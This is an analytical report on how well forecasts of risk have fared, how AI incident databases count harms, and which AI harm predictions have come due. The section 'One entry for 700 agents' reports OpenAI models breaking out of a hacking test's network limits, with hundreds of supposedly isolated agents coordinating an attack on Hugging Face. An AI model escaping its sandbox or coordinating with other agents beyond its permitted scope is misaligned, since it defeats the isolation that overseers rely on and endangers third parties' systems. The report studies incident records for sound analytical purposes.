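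Government forecasters were close on federal repair costs, too optimistic about reactors and too pessimistic about Y2K abroad. Academics were not clearly more accurate. If Y2K did no measurable damage, Anderson's 1998 odds scored worse than giving every outcome equal odds. Müller expected failures to spread, and Clayton expected a growing fraud to shrink. Quiggin was right that Y2K would cause little disruption. Among operators, NASA's managers and engineers gave risk estimates that differed by a factor of 1,000.

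These cases do not support a ranking. Forecasts were better when forecasters had recent test results or were predicting work already under way than when they had to guess a failure rate.

A larger collection shows some difference between sources. The sociologist Allan Mazur examined 31 warnings about health risks from 1948 to 1971, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book. Warnings based on ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions proved valid more often than those from government officials or citizens' groups. Heavily promoted warnings were as likely to be valid as others. But Mazur judged whether each danger was real, so his findings are weak evidence of who best estimates a danger's size.

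### Research on expert judgement

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from more than 280 political and economic experts over about twenty years, and published the results in 2005. On average, the experts did little better than someone who gave every outcome equal odds, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who applied one big theory to everything. Experts whom the media sought out most tended to be more overconfident.

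*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, concludes from earlier studies that specialists are often poor forecasters in their own fields. In his forecasting tournaments, Tetlock identified "superforecasters", who are consistently accurate on short-range questions.

A 2022 tournament asked 169 specialists and superforecasters about nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports results for the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Superforecasters were about as accurate as specialists answering questions in their own fields. Individual forecasters did not beat a rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. That rule would also have done well on Y2K, but it would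 not have predicted the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

The specialists expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on some subjects and less accurate on others. Across four measures of AI progress, they gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, against 9.7% from the superforecasters. But their median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 60 times too high, while the superforecasters' was 32 times too high. Adjusting the specialists' forecasts for excessive optimism about technology would have improved those on carbon capture but worsened those on AI.

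The median of many forecasts was substantially more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. In a similar comparison for Y2K, the economists surveyed in 1999 expected on average only a small effect on growth, while Yardeni, the best-known pessimist, expected a recession.

In the tournament, accuracy on the short-range questions showed no meaningful link to beliefs about catastrophes by 2100. So far, then, a good short-range record is little help in deciding whose estimate of a catastrophe decades away to trust.

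### Remembered alarms and forgotten harms

The forecasts in the table are famous, which could make false alarms look more common than they are. Mazur's cases were less likely to have been chosen because the warnings proved wrong, and he judged 18 of the 31 warnings valid. The cases came from an earlier collection by Edward Lawless, who chose controversies that had alarmed the public but didn't follow strict criteria.

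In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner checked 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation against later science. They found only four false alarms. One was the US government's 1976 plan to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu. Officials had noticed that flu epidemics struck in 1946, 1957 and 1968, and some scientists expected the next one after another eleven years. About 40 million people were vaccinated, but the epidemic never came.

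Hansen and Tickner's count of four false alarms in 88 cases is probably too low. They counted a case only if a government had acted and there was high confidence that the danger did not exist. They excluded the supposed link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism because no government had restricted the vaccine. About a third of the cases were scientifically unsettled, so they could not be counted either. Y2K would also not count as a false alarm, because the fault was real.

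A real danger can be much smaller than predicted. Hansen and Tickner classify acid rain as a real risk because it damaged sensitive mountain forests in the eastern United States, although a 1996 government assessment found no known harm to most forests. Their results are good evidence that critics label too many warnings false, but do not measure how far forecasts overstated the harm.

The choice of cases also depends on who compiles them. The first volume of the European series in which Hansen and Tickner's study appeared covered only harms that governments had been too slow to prevent. Its editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they thought suitable.

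The table is likely to miss underestimates, as the case of asbestos shows. Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* lists asbestos among the hazards Mazur examined. A British factory inspector reported the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last type in common use until 1999. People who kept using asbestos rarely published a forecast of how many would die, and a forecast of zero would have had an undefined log error.

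Later forecasts of asbestos deaths were much more accurate. In 1995 the epidemiologist Julian Peto and three colleagues predicted that deaths of British men from mesothelioma, a cancer caused mainly by asbestos, would peak at 2,700 to 3,300 a year around 2020. Deaths levelled off at about 2,100 a year, so the log error was 0.11 to 0.20 over 25 years. Most of the men who would die had already breathed in the fibres by 1995, so the forecasters could estimate exposure from past asbestos use and did not have to guess how people would respond to the warning.

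## AI incident counts and the trends drawn from them

Researchers could check the asbestos forecast against official counts of deaths, but nobody keeps such a count for AI. The main public records of harm from AI are incident databases compiled mostly from news stories, and people often quote the incident totals as if they measured harm.

### How the databases collect incidents

The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, depends on submissions. Anyone can send in a news article, court filing or social media post, and human editors decide whether it describes a new incident. According to a talk by its founder, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), the database held 6,173 reports by May 2026. Editors combine reports of the same event, so these made up only about 1,500 incidents. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had made 84% of submissions, and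 that most contributors submit an incident when they happen to read about it.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor relies on software instead. A news service groups articles about the same event, and language models sort the groups into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated news. The software processes articles in a four-day window, so if a newspaper reports a death and the family sues two months later, the monitor may list two incidents. It also picks up articles that discuss a general type of harm rather than a single event.

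When Mengesha and colleagues compared the AI Incident Database with the OECD's AI incident monitor in 2026, the database had 1,460 incidents, while the monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. By mid-September, the monitor's combined total had passed 17,000, according to the OECD.

Duplicates explain part of the gap. In a study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues found 85 matching US entries in the monitor for 2024 and 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, four events remained. Lawsuits keep such cases in the news for months, so other subjects probably have fewer duplicates. Because the monitor searches news in many languages, it also finds events that the AI Incident Database misses. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the human-edited database has better records but favours English-language media and prominent events.

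In a third kind of record, the count depends heavily on whether "incident" includes events that caused no harm. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records about AI agents, systems that take actions such as running code or sending email. Of these, 184 (38%) involved actual harm. Another 199 were security flaws that researchers or companies had disclosed, and only two of those had harmed anyone.

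### Classification by language models

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the AI Incident Database's entries in five ways, including by type of risk, cause, and the severity of ten kinds of harm. It adds no incidents of its own.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test of this method. Two people with backgrounds in AI research separately classified 10 incidents, then discussed their differences and agreed on a joint answer for each. The researchers compared these answers with those of eight language models. For ratings with a natural order, such as severity, they used an agreement score that is 1 if two raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than expected by chance. Large disagreements lower the score more than small ones.

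The two people's agreement on severity scored only 0.31, which statisticians usually call "fair". Their agreement on the risk levels in the EU's AI Act scored 0.56. Several models matched or beat this human standard on severity, cause and type of risk, but four of the eight models did worse than chance on the EU risk levels. After the researchers clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human standard on all five classifications.

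That result may not hold for other incidents, because the researchers improved the instructions using the same 10 incidents. The standard for comparison, agreement between human raters, was also low for severity. If two careful readers often disagree about how serious an incident was, a reported change in average severity could come from a change of rater.

A language model can at least apply its judgement consistently. Opus 4.6 gave the same answer in 94% of repeated trials, against 69% for the least consistent model. A rater who is always too harsh can still detect a trend if the same rater judges every year. MIT plans to reclassify the whole database with its new model and instructions, which would keep old and new ratings comparable.

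### The rise in recorded incidents

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than the year before. The 2026 edition gives 362 for 2025, a further rise of 55%. The OECD's monitor also shows a steep rise. Its monthly count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026 and averaged 326 over six months, so in an average month it listed almost as many incidents as the human-edited database listed for all of 2025.

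A full count for 2026 is not available yet, but the database numbers its entries in order, which shows how fast editors are adding them. Atherton (2026), one of the editors, reports in his series *AI Incident Roundup* that they added 148 between May and July 2026. His 2025 and February 2026 roundups give the earlier numbers.

| Period | New entries |
|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 101 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 |
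| February to April 2026 | 109 |
| May to July 2026 | 148 |

By September, the database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, listed entry 1697. That number is 79 higher than the last one in the July batch.

At least 47 of the 148 entries concern events from before 2026, so the jump to 148 isn't necessarily a surge in incidents. Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo and searched for earlier cases there. At least 15 of the new entries concern Kosovo, equal to more than a third of the increase from the previous three months. Atherton warns that such clusters partly reflect what the editors chose to research. Editors also keep adding old events to the totals for past years, so the figure of 362 for 2025 will probably rise.

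### Harm, use and reporting

The number of recorded incidents depends on three things:

recorded incidents = AI use × harmful events per use × share of events recorded

According to Mengesha and colleagues, an event must pass through six steps to enter an incident database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record and tell someone who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident. A 55% rise in the incident count could come from a change at any of these steps.

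Suppose half of events pass each step. Only about 1.6% of them will reach the database. If the share passing each step rises from 50% to 55%, the number of recorded incidents grows by 77% with no change in harm:

(0.55/0.50)⁶ = 1.77

This invented example shows how slightly better reporting could produce a larger rise than the one in 2025.

There is evidence that both attention to AI and use of it have grown. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, a Time article (Booth, 2026), reports that Atherton accepts that the rise in incident counts partly reflects closer media scrutiny. The OECD says that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, so news about AI has grown faster than news about its failures. That does not mean harm has fallen, because many of the other stories are about investment or new products.

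Surveys depend less on journalists. In a survey by Stanford and the consultancy McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in both 2024 and 2025. But among the organisations that reported incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. The unchanged 8% suggests that problems did not spread to many more organisations, although some may not have noticed or admitted their incidents.

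Self-driving cars provide a better test, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compares these reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database recorded at most four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. Allowing for late news reports raised the correlation to no more than 0.20.

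The researchers also used each series to sort the months into phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two series gave the same phase in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. The database is at a slight disadvantage in this comparison because it also includes crashes outside California and cars with a human driver supervising. Even so, its monthly counts were almost useless as a guide to the number of collisions. The number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat, while incidents per mile seemed to fall, though the data were too sparse to be sure.

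Using their rough estimates for chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues gave a 59% chance that harm per conversation fell while use grew, a 10% chance that both rose, and a 32% chance that the evidence was too weak to tell. They could not classify the trend in cyberattacks or deepfake scams because attackers do not disclose how often they try and fail.

Adjusting for use can also change when a problem seems to have started. Recorded deepfake incidents surged in 2023, but *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, which adjusts for public attention and the popularity of deepfake software, dates the lasting increase to March 2022. Software popularity is a crude measure of use, so the exact month is doubtful, but the result held when the researchers varied their assumptions.

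Unadjusted claims spread faster than these corrections. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database wrote in a blog post that deepfake fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian said in a headline that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale, citing a "study".

### The forecast of a 6- to 11-fold rise

In 2025 a team at an AI forecasting hackathon predicted that the number of incidents recorded each year would rise 6- to 11-fold by 2030. The team used the AI Incident Database's yearly totals and MIT's labels for seven types of risk.

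For the totals, the team used Poisson regression, a standard method for modelling counts of separate events. In simplified form, its model was:

log(expected incidents) = a + b × year + c × years since 2021

The team estimated a, b and c from the data. The last term is zero before 2021, so it allows growth to speed up after that year. The formula gives the logarithm of the number of incidents, so a steady rise in its right-hand side means that the number grows by the same percentage every year. The team gave recent years more weight and did not allow the total to dip in the first forecast year. They scaled up the incomplete 2025 data using the share of a year's incidents that the database had usually recorded by the same month.

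A second model divided each total among the seven types of risk, with extra weight for types whose share had recently risen sharply. The team then ran many simulations with different growth rates and other assumptions to produce 90% ranges. The median forecast rose from 302 incidents in 2025 to 1,902 in 2030, with a 90% range of about 1,250 to 2,500 for 2030.

To test the model, the team forecast each year from 2022 to 2024 using only data from earlier years. It compared these forecasts with a naive baseline, the average of the previous three years increased by the average recent growth rate.

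| Year | Recorded | Model's forecast | Model's error | Baseline's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 91 | 7 | 3 |
| 2023 | 149 | 120 | 29 | 21 |
| 2024 | 215 | 204 | 11 | 55 |

The model's average error was 15.7 incidents, against 26.4 for the baseline. But the baseline was closer in two of the three years, and the model's average error was lower only because its 2024 forecast was much closer. The model's forecasts were too low every time.

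All three outcomes fell inside the model's 90% ranges, but this barely tested the model, because the team had widened the ranges after a narrower setting missed one of those same three years, 2023. Even without this adjustment, three successes would prove little, because ranges that contain the outcome only half the time would succeed three times in a row one time in eight. The tests also used forecasts for one year ahead, while the headline forecast was for five years ahead.

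The team calculated the headline multiples from the wrong year's count. It divided its range for 2030 by 215, which it described as the figure for 2025, but its own table gives 215 for 2024 and 302 for 2025. The rise over five years would be about 4- to 8-fold from 302, or about 3.5- to 7-fold from the 362 incidents that the database recorded for 2025. The error doesn't affect the forecast totals for 2030, but anyone who applied the headline multiples to the latest yearly count would expect far too many incidents.

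The forecast for 2025 was again too low. Its median of 302 incidents was 17% below the 362 in Stanford's report, a log error of −0.08, even though the team already had data for part of the year. Some of the difference may come from how incidents were counted, since the team had 215 for 2024 and Stanford had 233. A range for 2025 as wide as those in the earlier tests would easily have included 362.

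Some of the forecasts by type of risk were less accurate. The team expected incidents of misinformation to rise from 40 in 2024 to 64 in 2025, and those of discrimination and toxic content to rise from 26 to 37. Booth reports that misinformation and discrimination incidents both fell in 2025. The team had built its simulations so that they could not predict a decline in any type. The team correctly predicted that harms from people's interactions with chatbots would increase.

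The median forecast for 2026 is 438 incidents. Editors added 466 entries in the year to July 2026, but many of those describe older events, and editors will keep adding 2026 events for years. The forecast is plausible so far, but it is too early to score it.

The incident total in 2030 will depend on the editors as well as on AI. If it kept growing by 55% a year from 362, it would reach about 3,200, well above the team's forecast range. Human editors may be unable to process that many incidents, or they may use more software and find many more. Either would affect the forecast's score even if harm stayed the same.

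### One entry for 700 agents

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. According to OpenAI's account, summarised on the AI Incident Database's *ExploitGym* page, the models found a flaw in the test's software and went beyond the test's intended network limits. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack. The AI Incident Database (2026) lists all of this as Incident 1604, with 12 news reports.

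It is reasonable to record one break-in as one entry. Counting each agent would give 700 incidents, almost twice the database's total for 2025, but neither number measures the damage. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials, but found no sign of changes to public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

A different counting rule could overwhelm the trend. In September 2026, *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relayed an Axios report of tens of thousands of security incidents involving agents at OpenAI and other companies. If the database had given each one an entry, its total would have grown more than tenfold, mostly from incidents not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

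Entries also differ enormously in severity, but each adds one to the yearly count. In Incident 1484, an apparently AI-generated image misled officials in South Korea looking for an escaped wolf. Incident 1492 is a deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school, in which an AI targeting system may have played a part.

### Attempts to measure money and deaths

None of these databases publishes a total for money lost or people killed. Kumar and colleagues included a field for financial losses in their registry, but so few sources gave a figure that they left it out of their analysis.

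At least seven AI Incident Database entries from May to July 2026 mention sums of money in their titles. The sums range from about $2,000, lost in a voice-cloning scam in India, to $75 million in proceeds linked to users of a scam platform that reportedly used AI. The $75 million is more than 50 times the other six sums combined, and it covers everything those scam networks earned, including money they might have stolen without AI. A total based on these titles would therefore depend almost entirely on whether it included that one entry.

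Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how many harmful events each entry represented. For chatbots that encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm, they found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024, each describing one suicide. For 2025 they found 12 entries, which their software estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Nearly all of these cases came from two entries, one of them based on OpenAI's statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking, so the apparent increase in harm came from a company publishing a statistic.

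MIT's severity ratings do not require exact figures, but they cannot be added into a total either, because the scale ranks harms without measuring how much worse one level is than the next. The ratings can still reveal gaps in the record. According to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, only one incident has rated above "negligible" for direct environmental damage. Journalists are more likely to report a crash or a scam than a gradual increase in pollution.

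The FBI's complaint data are more useful than any of these databases for estimating financial losses. The $893 million in AI-related losses that the FBI reported for 2025 came from about 22,000 complaints, roughly 60 times the number of incidents of all kinds that the AI Incident Database recorded that year. There is no comparable source for deaths.

### What a usable record would need

Aviation has relied on incident reports for decades. Kumar and colleagues note that NASA, which runs a voluntary reporting system, warns that its reports cannot show how often a problem occurs in total or provide a stable trend. The share of events that people report is unknown and can change. Investigators can still learn from a report how something went wrong, even if they don't know how common the problem is. Kumar and colleagues treat their own registry the same way, recommending it for finding gaps in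 safety tests but not for estimating failure rates.

An incident dataset would need a fixed counting rule before it could be used to test forecasts of total harm. Sidhu and colleagues list the lack of such a rule among the field's unsolved problems. Kumar and colleagues offer a partial solution, in which a campaign of attacks gets one record, however many victims it has, and actual harm is kept separate from demonstrations that harm was possible. Their rules helped them reduce 602 candidate records to 487.

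Each entry would also need the dates when the event happened, when someone detected it and when editors added it. Analysts could use these dates to estimate how many recent events are still missing. The entry would need the number of people harmed and the money lost, with a range where the figure is uncertain. Editors would write "unknown" where there is no evidence, because a blank cell could be mistaken for zero. Sidhu and colleagues would also like better records of near misses, which other high-risk industries collect routinely. Damaged seals on the Space Shuttle's boosters were near misses that served as warnings.

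New laws will produce some of this information, but the public may not see it. The EU's AI Act gives companies 2 to 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the Act does not require authorities to combine or publish these reports. California's law on frontier models covers only a few developers and the most serious events. Companies also have a reason to keep poor records. McGregor notes that the same data that can help them improve a product can also expose them to lawsuits.

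Even if companies disclosed every incident they detected, their monitoring would miss some. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38% of incidents. A good record would therefore accept reports from users as well as companies.

Finally, the record would need a measure of how much AI systems are used. Mengesha and colleagues suggest stating each question in a fixed form, such as "How many conversations about self-harm in a year led a chatbot to give a dangerous answer?" They recommend publishing no estimate if the plausible answers differ by more than a factor of 100. California's rules for testing self-driving cars come closest to what forecasters need. Companies must report each collision within ten days and their total autonomous miles every year, so anyone can check a forecast of collisions per mile.

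## Predictions of AI harm that have come due

No record measures the total harm from AI well enough to score a forecast of it. But analysts, governments and expert panels have made narrower predictions about hacking, elections, lawsuits and fraud, and the dates for some of them have passed.

### Misuse by criminals and hackers

In February 2018 Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 co-authors published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on attacks that were already possible or might be within five years. They expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper and more common, and to make new kinds possible. They thought the attacks would be "especially effective, finely targeted" and "difficult to attribute". Their scenarios included personalised phishing emails, fake videos of politicians and a cleaning robot that carries a bomb into a finance ministry.

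The five-year period covered by *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) ended in February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A few of the predicted misuses had occurred by then. In 2019 fraudsters reportedly cloned an executive's voice to take about $243,000 from a British energy firm, and in March 2022 a crude fake video showed Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to surrender. Neither started a wave of similar attacks. Brundage and his colleagues were right about several types of misuse but seem to have expected them too early. Slow adoption explains this better than mitigation does, because convincing text and voice generators were hard to obtain for most of the period. The report gave no probabilities, so nobody can score the calibration of its forecasts.

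The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, published in October 2023, is easier to check. Its analysts looked about 18 months ahead and defined words such as "unlikely" as ranges of probability. The table scores five of their predictions, using the middle of each range.

| Prediction to 2025 | Stated chance | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
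| Generative AI is "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking" | 25–35% that it would | It did not | 0.09 |
| Technical progress is "unlikely" to slow | 25–35% that it would | It did not | 0.09 |
| Open-source models are "highly unlikely" to overtake the best commercial ones | 10–20% that they would | They did not | 0.02 |
| Criminals' use of AI is "highly likely" to speed up scams, fraud, child abuse images and other crimes | 80–90% | Probably happened | 0.02 |
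| Threats that nobody anticipated will "almost certainly" emerge | 95–100% | Happened | Under 0.01 |

The hacking prediction held only briefly. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to do 80–90% of the work in a spying campaign, with people making only a few important decisions. The prediction about criminals is harder to judge because nobody knows how much fraud depended on AI. The evidence on abuse images is clearer. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024.

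All five predictions came out the way the analysts thought more likely. If the predictions were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get all five right about 35% of the time, so the result does not show that the analysts should have been more confident. Two of the five concern technical progress rather than harm, and the last was easy to get right.

The analysts worded some of their most alarming predictions more vaguely. They wrote that synthetic media "could comprise a large proportion of online content" by 2026, which would be true whatever happened. They also expected political risks to become as significant as digital ones by 2025, but did not say how to compare the two.

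A narrower question on Metaculus, a forecasting website, had a clear answer. *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) asked whether language models would play an important part in a major cyberattack before 2025. The 132 forecasters' final estimate was 0.4%, and no such attack happened. Their Brier score was almost zero, but they made that estimate at the end of 2024, when the period was nearly over. Their estimates from September 2023, when the question opened, would be a better test.

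### Deepfakes and the 2024 elections

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum's *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing* (2024) ranked misinformation and disinformation as the world's most severe risk over the next two years, when almost three billion people were due to vote. It warned that they "may radically disrupt electoral processes in several economies", and that generative AI would make this worse. The Forum ranked other harmful outcomes of AI 29th. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians to "an atomic bomb" that could change how people voted, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*.

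Later that year Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, examined 78 uses of AI in elections worldwide that WIRED magazine had collected. They report in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* that 39 involved no attempt to deceive. A Californian candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making similar material without AI, by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in each of the other 39 cases.

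Simpler fakes were much more common. The News Literacy Project, which tracked false claims about the US election, found seven times as many "cheap fakes" as AI-generated ones. Cheap fakes include slowed-down or misleadingly cut videos. In India, someone cut the word "not" from an opposition leader's speech so that he appeared to predict his opponent's victory. In Bangladesh, cheap fakes outnumbered deepfakes by more than 20 to 1.

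Kapoor and Narayanan were checking a view they had already defended in print, and their list would miss any deepfake that nobody recognised. Counting fakes also doesn't measure how many votes they changed. But the German Marshall Fund's separate list had only 133 entries, although it began in September 2023. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found no significant evidence that AI had changed election results.

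The Forum warned about all false information, whether or not anyone used AI, and by that standard one country, Romania, came close to what it described. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence agencies described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the leading candidate. Paid influencers and networks of accounts seem to have mattered more than deepfakes. The annulment was a serious disruption, but the Forum had warned of several. The forecast also can't be scored as a probability, because the Forum said only that such disruption "may" happen.

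Mitigation explains little of the gap between the warnings and the outcome. Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering some election questions. The best-known deepfake was a robocall in which a copy of President Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters not to vote in a primary. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, the recording took 20 minutes and $1 to make, and the political consultant behind it faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. Nobody repeated the tactic in that campaign. The penalties may have deterred imitators, though a jury acquitted the consultant in 2025.

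But penalties and chatbot restrictions did not stop people from making fakes by other means, and those fakes did not cause the predicted upheaval either. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI makes false material easier to produce but no easier to distribute. They add that most people who believe it already agree with its message, so extra fakes compete for the same audience. If they are right, the forecasters' main mistake was overestimating the harm from each fake.

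Tests in 2026 also suggest that safeguards were too weak to explain why so little harm occurred. Researchers at the Brennan Center, a US policy institute, tried to get popular chatbots to support false election claims. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that the chatbots consistently rejected conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves.

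Slow adoption may explain part of the miss. Before the November 2026 midterms, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks US political advertising, identified 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) puts spending in the 2024 cycle at $50,000. Some of this more than 2,700-fold rise could come from better detection. The figures also measure spending, some of which would have gone to ordinary advertisements anyway, rather than how many voters the advertisements misled. The Forum's two-year forecast period ended before the midterms, so trouble in those elections would not have made its forecast right.

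Chatbots can also mislead voters by accident, whereas the 2024 warnings concentrated on deliberate deception. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a survey in which 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. In a separate test, chatbots were accurate about 92–95% of the time on most questions about when, where and how to vote, and did worse in Spanish. If each of those adults had asked one such question, about four to six in every 1,000 US adults would have received a wrong answer. Many more people see AI summaries in search results, so the true number could be higher. Nobody has measured how many people missed a vote because of a chatbot's mistake.

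### Gartner's "death by AI" claims

In a press release dated 21 October 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that "'death by AI' legal claims will exceed 2,000" by the end of 2026. But SiliconANGLE (2025) reported the figure that day as 1,000, and a copy of the press release on an Australian website also has 1,000. Gartner therefore seems to have doubled the number later without changing the date. If the true count turns out to be 1,500, only the original prediction will have been right.

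With less than a month left, no public body has published a count, and the prediction's wording does not make clear what to count. Gartner links the claims to wrongful deaths, while SiliconANGLE describes claims over safety failures ranging from self-driving car accidents to bad medical advice. Each relative of a victim could file a separate claim, or one claim could cover a whole group. Gartner also does not say whether older claims count or how large a part AI must have played in the death.

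The forecast of 2,000 claims seems high, given that the AI Incident Database had fewer than 1,700 entries in total in September 2026 and most of them did not involve a death. This is weak evidence, because the database misses many events and one event can lead to several claims. The forecast's vague wording is the larger problem, because whether it comes true could depend on how strictly its terms are defined.

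Gartner repeated the forecast in April 2026, this time as more than 2,000 claims worldwide. It used the forecast to advise companies' lawyers to consider insurance against AI risks (Gartner, 2026). The forecast does not include how many claims are likely to succeed or how much they would cost, which companies would need to know to decide how much cover to buy.

### Fraud losses by 2027

Deloitte's forecast that generative AI could enable US fraud losses to reach $40 billion by 2027 is still open. Deloitte gives the growth rate as 32% a year from $12.3 billion in 2023, but that would produce only about $37 billion. Reaching $40 billion takes 34%. At that rate, losses would have been $22.2 billion in 2025, when victims reported $20.9 billion to the FBI. The forecast was about 6% too high at the halfway point, a log error of 0.03.

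Losses rose by 26% in 2025, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million*, but would have to rise by 38% a year to reach $40 billion in 2027. If they kept growing at 26%, they would reach about $33 billion, and the log error would be 0.08. Deloitte's conservative scenario for 2027 was about $22 billion, according to Biometric Update's *Deloitte predicts losses of up to $40B from generative AI-powered fraud*. Reported losses had nearly reached that amount by 2025.

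The error is much larger for email fraud, which is one part of the total. Deloitte thought email fraud could cost $11.5 billion by 2027 if criminals adopted AI aggressively, up from $2.7 billion in 2022. At a steady growth rate, losses would have reached $6.4 billion by 2025. IC3, the FBI's complaint centre, recorded only $3 billion for business email compromise that year. Losses would have to almost quadruple in two years to reach $11.5 billion.

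Reported losses from investment fraud rose from about $4.6 billion in 2023 to $8.6 billion in 2025, nearly half of the increase in all internet crime losses, while business email losses hardly changed. Deloitte had used email fraud as its example of a crime that AI would help to grow. A bank that followed this example might have spent too much on checking payment requests and too little on spotting customers sending their savings to fake investment sites.

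These comparisons treat the $40 billion as a forecast of all internet crime. If it covered only fraud committed with AI, the FBI's 2025 figure for such fraud would have to rise about 45-fold by 2027 to match it. As a forecast of all internet crime it is on track, but that is weak evidence about harm from AI, because losses reported to the FBI were growing quickly before generative AI became popular.

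### What forecasting panels expected of AI

Forecasters have made the opposite mistake about what AI systems can do. In the 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters estimated how well AI would perform on several tests. The table gives the average or individual probabilities they assigned to the results AI systems later achieved, as reported by the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Result that AI achieved | Specialists' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
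|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On the Olympiad question, the specialists' forecast had a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' had 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. These four questions are closely related, though, because one period of rapid progress in language models affected them all.

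The institute's newer panel made a similar error. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. That is about 6% a year if the chance is the same every year. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. Independent mathematicians checked that proof by computer (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

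The 60% forecast gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16 because the event happened before 2040. The score doesn't depend on how early it happened, so a 60% forecast from a panel that expected a solution in 2039 would score the same as one from a panel that expected it in 2026.

The panel then underestimated progress over a few weeks. In April and May 2026, its members forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. On 8 May, 18 days after the survey opened and before it closed, the evaluator METR published a result of 3.1 hours, which closed more than four-fifths of the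 gap between the opening record and the experts' median forecast.

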